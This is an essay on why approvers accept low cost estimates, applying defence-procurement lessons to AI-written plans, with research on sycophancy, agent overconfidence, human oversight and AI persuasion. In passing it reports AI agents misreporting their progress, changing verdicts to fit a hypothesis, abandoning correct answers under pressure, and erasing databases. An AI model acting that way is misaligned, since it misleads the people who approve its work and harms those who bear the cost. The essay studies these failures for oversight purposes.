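A person still has to approve a plan that an AI system writes, and that person may gain from a low estimate. The AI system, like a French procurement engineer, does not depend on an army or navy chief for promotion, and it has no factory to keep busy. Letting AI draft the plans could therefore remove much of the problem if low estimates came only from the ambitions of the people who propose projects.

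### Drexler's open agency model

In *The Open Agency Model*, Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, describes how people might use AI for large tasks such as building a factory or developing a drug. He was responding to the common picture of a single powerful AI agent that plans internally and then acts on its plans. In his model, a person states a goal and several AI systems write different plans for reaching it. Other AI systems compare and criticise the plans, and most are thrown away. The person chooses one, and separate systems carry it out in steps, each with a budget and a schedule. Further systems monitor the results so that people can revise the plan.

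Drexler's follow-up, *Role Architectures*, describes choice as "a human function". His main concern is safety. If one system writes a plan for others to carry out, people must be able to read and inspect the plan, and a mistake in any one step should do limited damage. In his travel-planning example, the AI suggests trips and the bounded task is making the reservations.

Drexler points out that large human projects have always divided the work in a similar way, and Drexler's model does look a lot like British defence buying. The AI proposers act as the project team and the bidders, the AI critics as the scrutiny staff, and the person who chooses as the Investment Approvals Board. The sponsor, who wanted the project enough to ask for plans, is the hardest to place, because Drexler leaves open whether that person should also choose between the plans. When one person does both, the AI critics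 are the only check on the project before approval, and the person can ignore them.

### Whether an AI proposer gains from approval

An AI system doesn't gain from approval the way an army gains a vehicle. It may still produce flattering plans if its developers trained it on answers people liked, or if users drop systems whose plans disappoint them.

Developers usually train a model first to predict text, then to imitate example answers, and finally to produce the kind of answer that people prefer when they compare two. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) offers a theory of how this last stage can make a model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with users who are wrong. If people tend to prefer answers that accept their assumptions, the training rewards agreement as well as accuracy.

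But the preference stage may matter less than this suggests. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. Before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after it, and preference training raised their scores in only four of nine comparisons. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that the answers people preferred were only somewhat more validating on average, and that the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Developers also choose the example answers, though, so a model could learn to please people without any preference training.

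Users also select models. *Role Architectures* says that people will spread the systems whose results appeal to them, and compares this to the breeding of crops, which produced tobacco as well as corn. A commenter on Drexler's post raised a similar worry about the whole arrangement, arguing that even if each AI system is mostly well behaved, there is strong pressure towards plans that win a larger budget. Another commenter replied that every wrong answer is recorded in a log and people will stop using a system they catch giving one, which is a good answer if somebody reads the log.

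Agreeing with a user is also different from understating a cost, and the evidence on AI forecasts is mixed. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked three AI models to estimate the chance that an agent built on the same model would complete a programming task. Before work began, Gemini 3 Pro's average estimate was 99%, but its agent succeeded 22% of the time. *Blind Spots* (2026) found that every model it tested was overconfident before starting, by 13 to 41 percentage points. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, found that coding agents consistently underestimated their use of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for.

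Overestimating the chance of success makes a cost estimate too low, even when the price of each attempt is right. If an attempt costs £10 and the programmer repeats it until one works, a system's estimate of a 70% chance of success implies an average cost of about £14 per finished task. If the real chance is 35%, the average cost is about £29.

Agents' forecasts of time, by contrast, tend to be too high. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, gave newer agents 222 tasks and compared their forecasts with the actual times. Between 63% and 83% of the forecasts were too high, depending on the agent. GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts were typically about three times the actual time. An approver who relied on these forecasts would turn down some work that was worth doing, which is the opposite of the problem in defence.

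None of these experiments gave the forecaster anything to gain from a low figure, so they measure ordinary error. AI plans may not always be optimistic, but even if a system's estimates are unbiased, a person who picks the cheapest of many plans will tend to pick one whose cost was underestimated. This is the optimiser's curse, and AI makes it easy to produce many plans.

### Whether the approver gains, and who pays

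People have obvious reasons to approve an AI plan, since they can finish something today or start something nobody would otherwise have had time for. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of engineers who use coding agents, a quarter of respondents described tasks they would otherwise have put off or handed to someone else. Only one of 44 said the work would have happened anyway, but more slowly. This is a benefit, but it also means there is often no earlier version of the job whose cost could show that the plan is too optimistic.

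Engineers surveyed in the same study reported how many hours their own AI tools had saved them, but their answers left out the time they spent on material that colleagues had produced with AI. If one engineer saves two hours and two colleagues each spend 90 minutes checking the result, the team has lost an hour, even though the first engineer can truthfully report a saving.

### Whether a better figure is available

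For short tasks, the approver can usually get a better figure cheaply, because a trial run costs about as much as one attempt at the task. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) used a single run of a coding task to predict its cost under other settings, and the predictions had a correlation of 0.72 with the actual costs (1 would be a perfect match). When Bai and colleagues asked models to predict their own token use without a trial, the correlation was at most 0.39. The trial run does the same job as the assessment phase in defence buying.

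A second AI check is also cheap. Kaddour and colleagues asked an AI reviewer to estimate whether finished code was correct, which cost $0.23 a task. Telling the reviewer to look for faults first raised the cost to $0.52 and cut overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. The reviewers were still too confident, but a programmer who skips the check can hardly claim that no better estimate was available.

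An official cannot do a trial run of a ten-year programme. They can compare it with earlier programmes, as Gray recommended, but there may be only a few, and each will differ in some important way.

### Whether a failing plan stops

AI systems are often poor judges of when to give up. Bai and colleagues found that models generally used more tokens on problems that every model failed than on those that every model solved, probably because they had no reliable way to recognise tasks they could not solve. In *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent trying to improve a machine-learning method reported that its work was in a "strong state" when it scored about 17 and the method it was supposed to beat scored 3,395. The agent attributed poor results to the settings or the length of training and did not question its approach.

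People can stop work planned by an AI more easily than a ministry can cancel a warship, because stopping it doesn't close a factory or lead MPs to object. Drexler also recommends carrying out plans in small steps and reviewing each one. But Initial Gate was also a small early commitment, and the ministry rarely cancelled a project after it, so small steps limit the loss only if the reviewer sometimes rejects one.

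### Three approvers

The conditions vary a great deal with the job, so the table compares three people. Its entries are inferences from the conditions, because none of these studies followed an AI-written business case or public programme to its final cost.

| | Programmer approving a coding agent's plan | Manager taking an AI-written business case to a board | Official choosing among AI-written ten-year programmes |
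|---|---|---|---|
| Does a low figure help the approver or sponsor? | Hardly | Yes, it helps the project past the board | Yes, the programme can start during the official's posting |
| Who pays if it is wrong? | Mostly the programmer, within the hour | The company, over the next year or two | Taxpayers, after the official has left |
| Could they get a better figure? | Yes, from a trial run | Yes, from past projects and a second check | Partly, as there are few comparable programmes |
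| Will a failing plan stop? | Usually | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Likely fault | Credulity | Complicity, if a higher figure goes unreported | Complicity |

Credulity means believing a low estimate when you are the one who loses by it. A coding agent might tell a programmer that it can repair a payment page in 20 minutes when the job takes 90. He could have run a trial but chose not to, so he meets two of the three conditions for buyer complicity. He does not meet the third, gaining from the low estimate, because he lost the 70 minutes himself. He will probably be more careful next time. Credulous people need better information, and most will use it.

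Even experienced programmers can be credulous. One participant in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software workers grant permissions to AI agents, often approved requests without much thought because they were "in a rush to deliver something". Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company, Microsoft, for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Some planned the work with their agents before it began, which let them question the approach. But some also treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, although code can pass its tests and still be broken.

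The programmer's mistake becomes complicity when someone else bears the loss. He may approve code he does not understand and leave a colleague to repair it next year, or his employer may be paying for the tokens. Dhanorkar and colleagues mention a Replit agent that erased databases, and a mistake like that can harm customers who never saw the plan. The length of the job is therefore only a rough guide, and it matters more whether the person who approved the plan also bears the loss.

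The manager is a sponsor, because the board makes the decision. Suppose she wants a new booking system and asks an AI system to write the business case. It estimates a cost of £3m. She asks it to assume fewer changes and a faster start, and it lowers the estimate to £2m. If she shows the board both figures and defends the assumptions, she has acted properly. If she submits only the £2m figure, she commits the most serious degree of complicity. The AI system may have written nothing false, since it accurately costed the assumptions she gave it.

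She is still easier to check than a ministry. Her board can ask another AI system to examine the case that afternoon, and she will probably still work there when the bills arrive. But if the board members want the booking system as much as she does, they may prefer not to ask for a second review.

The official's position is closest to the one Gray described, since he will probably have changed jobs before anyone knows the cost. British officials already have some of the tools. In *Hacking major projects*, Grindlay (2026) describes Cub, a prototype that her team built in a day at the National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority (NISTA), which oversees the government's major projects. Cub turns early project papers into a full plan with a risk register and cost tracking.

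The authority has also built an AI tool, Scout, to help reviewers check projects. According to NISTA's *Supporting assurance reviews for government's infrastructure projects*, Scout is still in testing and can search the bundles of up to 150 documents that reviewers now spend days reading. The projects under review have a total cost of more than £805bn, so faster checking could be valuable. But if AI tools with similar training write the plans and check them, the checking tool may miss the same problems as the planning tool.

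The law and the rules still treat the person who approves an AI plan as its author. The defence minister Luke Pollard told an MP in April 2026, in the written answer *Ministry of Defence* (2026), that officials may draft policy with approved AI tools but remain responsible for approving the result. The senior responsible owner for Ajax also had clear responsibility on paper, but little power to act on it. An official who has a week to choose among ten AI-written programmes may be in a similar position.

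### Asking again until the figure suits

AI gives sponsors a new way to get a lower estimate. A sponsor who asked a project team for one had to persuade people, some of whom might object or remember the request. A firm that agreed to an impossible price could lose a lot of money, as BAE did on Nimrod. An AI system loses nothing by giving a lower answer, and the sponsor can ask it 20 times in a morning.

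Suppose the armoured vehicle will cost £140m and an AI system estimates the cost honestly, with random errors that have a standard deviation of £20m. The sponsor asks for an estimate repeatedly, starting afresh each time.

| Times asked | Lowest answer, on average | Typical error of the average answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £140m | £20m |
| 5 | £117m | £9m |
| 20 | £103m | £4m |
| 100 | £90m | £2m |

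After 20 requests, the sponsor's lowest estimate is about £103m for a £140m vehicle, even though the system has no bias. The average of the 20 answers will usually be within a few million pounds of the true cost. Asking many times is therefore good practice if the sponsor reports all the answers, but reporting only the lowest misleads the board. The example assumes that the errors are independent, but in practice the answers would share some errors, so the lowest would not fall as far and the average would be less accurate.

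The sponsor can also argue with the system. Yang and colleagues tested models by having a user dispute a correct answer with increasingly forceful objections. The finished models abandoned the correct answer between 43% and 68% of the time. These were small open models, and the strongest commercial systems may give in less often.

The closest evidence on choosing between answers comes from data analysis. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had AI agents analyse three datasets about 5,000 times. They told some agents that the hypothesis was implausible and encouraged others to search for support. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most leading instructions than under the most sceptical ones. An AI auditor rejected many of the worst analyses, but the instructions still affected the results of those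 that passed. Telling an agent only that the hypothesis was plausible had a much smaller effect than telling it to look for support.

In other experiments, agents resisted pressure more. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), researchers told two agents to pick the defensible result that best matched a hypothesis. The estimates barely moved, but one agent still changed its written verdict to support the hypothesis. The other produced fewer supporting results than before. By analogy, a board should look at the numbers in an AI-written case and not only at the summary. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), similar pressure did not reduce accuracy, and one agent's score rose from 62% to 74%. Those agents were reproducing published results, so each task had a right answer. A ten-year cost forecast has no right answer yet, so pressure may affect it more.

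Complicity could also become much harder to prove, because discarded answers may leave no record. *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026) notes that an AI assistant keeps no audit trail of earlier attempts unless the analyst deliberately creates one. Gray learned of the ministry's unused estimates because somebody had written them down. If a sponsor discards an AI's £140m answer, a later reviewer may find only the £103m one.

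### Independent checks and scored forecasts

The approver can use the same cheap tools. A board could get its own AI estimate of every project, including those it rejects, which would be expensive with human estimators. It could also require the sponsor to hand over every prompt and answer. Bertran and colleagues similarly recommend that researchers publish the full spread of results and the prompts beside their conclusion.

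However, estimates from several AI models are not necessarily independent. Kaddour and colleagues found that their three models agreed on 87% of tasks when predicting, before work began, whether they would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. A board that took the agreement as confirmation would make the same mistake as an official who trusts bids that only repeat his own hint. When the researchers told the models to look for faults, the models agreed on only 44% of tasks, but 38% of those shared predictions were right.

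Correcting estimates against a record of past results may work better than asking for more opinions. For the GPT model in the same study, a simple statistical correction, fitted to its record of successes and failures, nearly eliminated the gap between predicted and actual success. The instruction to look for faults removed only about a quarter of it. Unlike a sponsor, an AI model does not lower its estimates in response to a mark-up unless somebody retrains it or tells it about the mark-up. This is an inference, and the person who writes the prompts can still adjust to the correction.

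A programmer could learn in a couple of days whether an AI system's estimates are sound. If he approves ten plans a day and records for each an estimate that the work should have a 50% chance of exceeding, about ten of the first 20 should overrun. If 15 or more do, the estimates are probably too low, since sound ones would produce that result only about 2% of the time. Yet in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with coding agents, only 20% of developers logged or audited what their agents did, so most programmers could correct their own credulity but don't.

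The official would have to wait ten years for his first result. He could test an AI estimator on finished programmes instead, but its training data may include reports of their overruns. Bertran and colleagues had this problem in pilot runs, where some agents repeated published findings without analysing the data. A system trained on reports of how Ajax turned out would look like a much better forecaster than it is.

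One possible remedy is to set the question before the model that will answer it exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes this for researchers who might otherwise adjust their prompts until they get the result they want. The researcher publishes the prompts, the method and the rules for which future models count, then runs the analysis on the first eligible model released. In tests on 20 models, prompts that had produced a false result on one model did not do so on the next in about 73% of cases. When the team followed its own procedure, six of seven such prompts did not produce the false result on the new model.

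A ministry could do the same with cost estimates. The sponsor would submit the vehicle's description and the exact prompt, and the approver would run them on a model released later, so the sponsor could not try out wordings on that model in advance. Nobody has tested this on project costs, and it would not correct for a description that leaves out the better radios the army plans to ask for after approval.

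## What experiments show about people judging AI advice and plans

An official who approves a programme plan written by AI may wait ten years to learn what the programme costs. Researchers can test parts of the argument in an hour by measuring whether people favour an adviser who sounds sure and how carefully they check a request before approving it.

### Confident advisers

An AI proposer that gives a firm low figure has an advantage if approvers take confidence as a sign of knowledge. Price and Stone (2004) tested this with human advisers in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*. College students judged two fictional financial advisers, who each gave the chance that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, so stocks he gave a 70% chance rose about 70% of the time. The other was overconfident and gave more extreme percentages than his results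 justified. In all three experiments the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser, and his confidence affected how much they thought he knew.

The students preferred extreme forecasts, which aren't necessarily low. But low estimates are often falsely precise. For the armoured vehicle, an estimate of "£100m" sounds better informed than "between £85m and £130m", although the range contains more information.

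Advisers respond to this preference. In experiments reported in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (Radzevick and Moore, 2011), advisers sold their advice. They were overconfident even when each had a single customer to themselves, and their overconfidence helped them sell. They became more overconfident when they had to compete for customers. Defence firms bidding against each other face similar pressure, and AI companies might too.

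Showing people an adviser's record should help, but how much is less clear. Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, a blog post on Moore's work, describes a game in which people bought advice on strangers' weights. In later rounds they tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confident advisers had a stronger effect.

In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) found a stronger effect when the adviser's record was easy to see. They asked 184 people, mostly students, to estimate ten people's weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. Each participant had a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen full-body pictures and claimed to be either about 95% or about 30% sure. On the first five photographs, the adviser was either always right or always wrong by at least two ten-pound bands, and participants learned the true weight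 each time.

Accurate advisers gained credibility by sounding sure, while those who were sure and wrong got low ratings. In a second experiment, the researchers hid the advisers' accuracy or charged people to see it, and confident advisers kept their influence whether or not they were right. People were also less interested in buying the records of more confident advisers.

So a firm figure may make an approver less likely to look for a better one, which is part of buyer complicity. But these participants had no reason to want a wrong answer, since accuracy raised their chance of winning a $100 prize, so their errors were closer to credulity than to complicity. The condition in which the record was hidden is also closer to the official's real situation.

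### Agreeable AI

Approvers may also favour an AI system because it agrees with them. According to the summary in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), an early study by Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that models abandoned correct answers under pressure and gave warmer feedback when users claimed the work as their own. The study also found that people comparing answers could favour the one that agreed with the user, even when it was no more truthful. The 2023 models are long out of date, but newer studies have found that people still like agreement.

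*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments. In the first, 804 people read an AI system's reply to an imaginary dispute. In the second, 800 people discussed a real dispute from their own lives with an AI system for eight rounds. In both, participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than less agreeable ones, trusted the sycophantic system more and were more willing to use it again. In the second experiment, people who talked to the sycophantic system also rated themselves about 25% higher for being in the right than people who talked to the less agreeable one.

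People can prefer an AI that agrees with them without mistaking its agreement for good advice. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people tried three unlabelled AI systems, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and chose which they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic system was picked by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who picked the challenging system were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

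In another of the group's experiments, 391 people rated a sycophantic system no higher than a neutral one for practical information. In a third, which lasted three weeks, participants who used the sycophantic system reported stronger intentions to act on its advice. A manager could therefore like an agreeable AI system and act on its business case without thinking its information was especially good.

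Those conversations were about personal matters, which often have no correct answer. Naveed and Fain studied something closer to office work. They used prompts to create four versions of the AI model GPT-5.4-mini and ran a standard test in which a user repeatedly disputes the model's answer. Then 200 people discussed three policy questions with one of the versions. The ratings in the table are on a five-point scale.

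| Version | Correct answers left after the user's objections | Respect, compared with the objective version | Satisfaction, compared with the objective version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 82% | | |
| No special instructions | 60% | 0.78 higher | 0.64 higher |
| Mildly sycophantic | 45% | 0.71 higher | 0.47 higher |
| Strongly sycophantic | 9% | 0.81 higher | 0.52 higher |

The objective version kept the most correct answers and received the lowest ratings. But the two sycophantic versions did no better with users than the ordinary one, which kept many more correct answers than they did. If this holds for plans, a company would have a reason to avoid a blunt AI proposer but would gain little from one that flatters more than usual.

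Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, so participants never had to choose between a right answer and a pleasant wrong one. Their prompts changed the system's tone as well as its willingness to agree, so people may simply have disliked its manner. In a separate study, 198 people revised two emails with feedback from one version of the system, and the quality of the final emails did not differ detectably between versions.

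Another of their tests is more relevant to the manager who wants a booking system. They asked each version for feedback on the same piece of work, with and without a statement that the user really liked it. Excluding ties, the ordinary version's feedback was more positive with the statement in 95% of comparisons, and the objective version's in 65%. A sponsor who tells an AI reviewer how much she likes her own business case will therefore probably get a kinder review, and she may not realise that her comment prompted it.

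These studies show that people reward agreement, but not that they reward low costs. A low estimate will please someone who already wants the project but may mean nothing to someone who doesn't.

### What agents predict about their own work

A confident AI plan is a problem only if the confidence is misplaced. The earlier evidence showed that agents tended to be too sure of succeeding but to overestimate how long they would take. Kaddour and colleagues tested whether forecasts become more reliable once the work is under way. They had three models attempt the same 100 programming tasks and asked for the chance of success before, during and after each one.

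| Model | Tasks completed | Average forecast before starting | Average forecast after reviewing the finished code | Average forecast after looking for faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Even after reading the finished code, the reviewing agents expected at least twice as many successes as there were. Reading the code may have made them worse at telling successes from failures. All three models did this slightly better before the work began than after an ordinary review, although the differences were too small to be statistically reliable with 100 tasks. In one example, an agent gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because it was unsure of a technical detail. After reading a plausible solution, the reviewing agent raised the figure to 82%, but the solution failed.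 A tidy AI-written business case could reassure a person in the same way.

Forecasts made during the work fell as it went on. The average for Claude Opus 4.5 dropped from 58% when a quarter of the work was done to 17% at three quarters. Confidence fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on those that failed, so the drop did not provide the kind of early warning that British defence buying lacked. An approver who stopped every job at the first sign of doubt would have stopped good and bad jobs alike. In *ResearchGym*, by contrast, the agent predicted improvement after it changed the code or launched a job, before it had run any test that could have supported the prediction.

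These models are about a year old, and newer ones complete much more programming work. The gap has probably narrowed on tasks of this difficulty, but it could be just as wide on the harder jobs that people now give to AI.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) proposes whole-task success as a better target for such forecasts. The agent states its confidence from 0 to 100 with every action, and researchers compare it with whether the whole task eventually succeeded. Judging each step separately would make less sense because a long task usually has several valid routes. Confidence in the whole task is also the right forecast for an approver to request, since a plan can fail even when every step looks sensible.

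### What people approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 97% of its requests for permission to run a command but only 61% of the plans it presented before starting work. They seem to read plans more critically than single commands, which is some evidence against the idea that people approve anything an AI system puts in front of them.

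The figures do not show why users rejected the other 39% of plans. A programmer might reject a plan for reasons unrelated to cost, such as that it would change the wrong file or that he had thought of something else he wanted. Anthropic also doesn't report how the approved plans turned out, so some rejected plans could have been sounder than some approved ones.

Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate is not evidence of carelessness. If 97% of requests are safe, approving 97% of them could be exactly right. To find out whether people were paying attention, Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. Once in each session, the firm replaced a permission request with an obviously dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for, and the command never ran.

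Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most manual approval with the checker, so it had an interest in the checker doing better. The testers were also working on a made-up project where a disaster would have hurt nobody. Programmers protecting their own files would probably be more careful.

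The decline within a session may be more relevant to the official than the average. If he reads ten long AI-written programmes in a week, he may check the last less carefully than the first. That inattention would make him credulous rather than complicit, unless he had arranged to have too little time to find anything wrong. Some programmers choose not to be asked to approve an AI agent's actions. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission requests or told the agent not to ask again about a type of command. This can be a sensible way to avoid interruptions, but it also removes a chance to find out that something is wrong.

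### What users expect AI to save them

People can also be too optimistic about their own work with AI, and this affects what they approve. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a trial of 16 experienced programmers run by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The programmers listed 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided, for each task, whether they could use AI.

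| Source of the figure | Change in time when programmers could use AI |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecasting | 39% less |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecasting | 38% less |
| The programmers, before each task | 24% less |
| The programmers, after the trial | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI therefore took about 119 minutes with it. The programmer had expected 76, so the task overran the forecast by about 57%. The programmers knew fairly well which tasks would take longer, as their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, but they misjudged how much AI would help.

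The programmers made almost the same error after doing all the work themselves. They spent many hours on the tasks without noticing that AI had slowed them down, although Flyvbjerg expected professionals to learn from their mistakes. They had no project to win or approver to impress, so their error is good evidence of sincere optimism.

The result applies to tools from early 2025. In a second trial, which began that August, METR (2026) collected data from 57 programmers on more than 800 tasks. Ten programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a likely range from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new programmers took an estimated 4% less, with a likely range from 15% less to 9% more, so neither result rules out a slowdown.

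METR thinks the true saving was larger. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI, and AI probably saved the most time on those tasks. The 24% saving programmers forecast in early 2025 may therefore have been wrong only for the tools of the time. Approvers have the same difficulty with any AI forecast based on older models, because a record of overruns can go out of date within months.

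Claims have grown since then. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents estimated a smaller increase in the value of their work, between 1.4 and 2 times. One would expect this gap if AI makes it quick to do things that were not worth doing before. METR looked closely at seven people who had reported especially large gains in value. It found public examples of work by only two of them, and judged that both had overstated the gain.

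METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. They knew about the first trial, and its evidence of past errors may have made them more careful. They may also do work that AI helps with less, or have become too sceptical. If knowing about past errors did make the difference, a board could get better estimates from a manager by first showing her how her company's last few AI-written plans turned out.

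### How well AI argues for a plan

An AI proposer can also argue for its plan and answer objections as the approver raises them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again.

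Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised agreement by an average of 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated. AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters. After about eight hours of further coaching, including practice against the AI system that had beaten them, the debaters were still about four points behind. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person.

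The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they give. They made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation. When the researchers limited an AI system to a debater's message length and writing speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were also poor at noticing errors. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other side had made things up.

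A long business case could persuade a board in the same way. If an AI system gives 37 reasons why the booking system will cost £2m, the number of reasons may persuade the members, even if one of them assumes that the requirements will never change. But the participants were judging public policy, and the researchers had told the AI systems to persuade them. A manager who asks for a neutral business case gives the AI system different instructions, though she could easily ask for a persuasive one instead.

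In the fourth experiment, an AI system persuaded people even when it cost them money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who talked to the AI system gave about 21p more, and those who talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7p more. The fundraisers were working by text, which may suit them less well than fundraising on the street. The donors knew exactly how much they were giving, unlike an approver who accepts a low estimate without knowing what the project will cost.

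Among the participants who answered again, after a median of ten months, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Fading helps less with plans than with opinions, because the board may have signed a contract before the effect fades.

### An experiment with matched plans

People in these studies trusted confident advisers, liked agreeable AI and missed errors, but they seldom had anything to gain from a wrong answer. None of the studies asked approvers to choose between an honest and a low estimate for the same work, or varied who would pay for an overrun, though a fairly simple experiment could do both.

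Each participant would choose between two AI proposers' plans for one job. The plans would have the same steps, length and tone, but one would estimate £140 and the other £100. The job would cost £140 whichever plan the participant approved. Matching the tone matters because Naveed and Fain could not separate people's dislike of disagreement from their dislike of the way it was expressed.

The approver has to gain from the low figure. Suppose a fixed funding rule starts 80% of jobs estimated at £100 and 30% of those estimated at £140, and the participant earns £2 if the job starts. Half of the participants would lose 5p of their own money for every £1 of overrun, which comes to £2 on the low plan. For the other half, a stranger in the study would lose the money instead. Half of each group would also see a record of each proposer's last 20 jobs, showing that the low-estimate proposer's jobs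 had cost 40% more than estimated on average and that the other proposer's estimates had been about right.

| Who pays for the overrun | Average earnings from approving the honest plan | Average earnings from approving the low plan |
|---|---|---|
| The approver | 60p | Nothing |
| A stranger | 60p | £1.60 |

An approver who has to pay should choose the low plan only if he expects the job to cost less than £125, because at that price the two plans earn him the same on average. If a stranger pays, the low plan earns the approver more whatever he expects the job to cost. The experimenters would ask each participant to forecast the job's final cost, with a small prize for a close answer. They would ask after the choice, because asking first might prompt people to question the estimate.

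The table gives the share of approvers who would choose the low plan if only one explanation were true.

| Condition | Credulity | Complicity | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approver pays, record hidden | Most | Few | Few |
| Stranger pays, record hidden | Most | Most | Few |
| Approver pays, record shown | Few | Few | Few |
| Stranger pays, record shown | Few | Most | Few |

The last condition is the most informative. An approver who has seen the record, forecasts a final cost of about £140 and still chooses the £100 plan when a stranger will pay meets all the criteria for buyer complicity. If most people chose the low plan when the record was hidden but not when it was shown, whoever was paying, they would have been credulous, and showing approvers the record would be a good remedy. If few people chose it in any condition, the argument about AI plans would be weaker than the defence evidence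 suggests.

Real people would probably show some of both. A participant might choose the low plan even though he had seen the record and would have to pay. A forecast near £100 would then mean he was credulous enough to ignore the evidence, while one near £140 would probably mean he had misunderstood the payments.

Another group could have the option to buy the record for 5p. Sah and colleagues found that confident advice made people less interested in buying this kind of information, but they did not vary who would bear the loss. If people bought the record when their own money was at risk but not when a stranger's was, they would be choosing not to find out in the second case, like an official who doubts an estimate but doesn't question it. This would be hard to detect in a ministry, because nobody records the questions officials decide not to ask.

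With 200 people in each of the four main groups, the experiment would have about a four in five chance of detecting a difference of 14 percentage points between two groups, and it could easily miss a smaller one. Small payments are also a weak substitute for what an official gains from a project. Someone who would not cheat a stranger for £1 might still accept a doubtful estimate for a warship he believes the country needs, so a finding of "neither" would be better evidence about the programmer than about the official.
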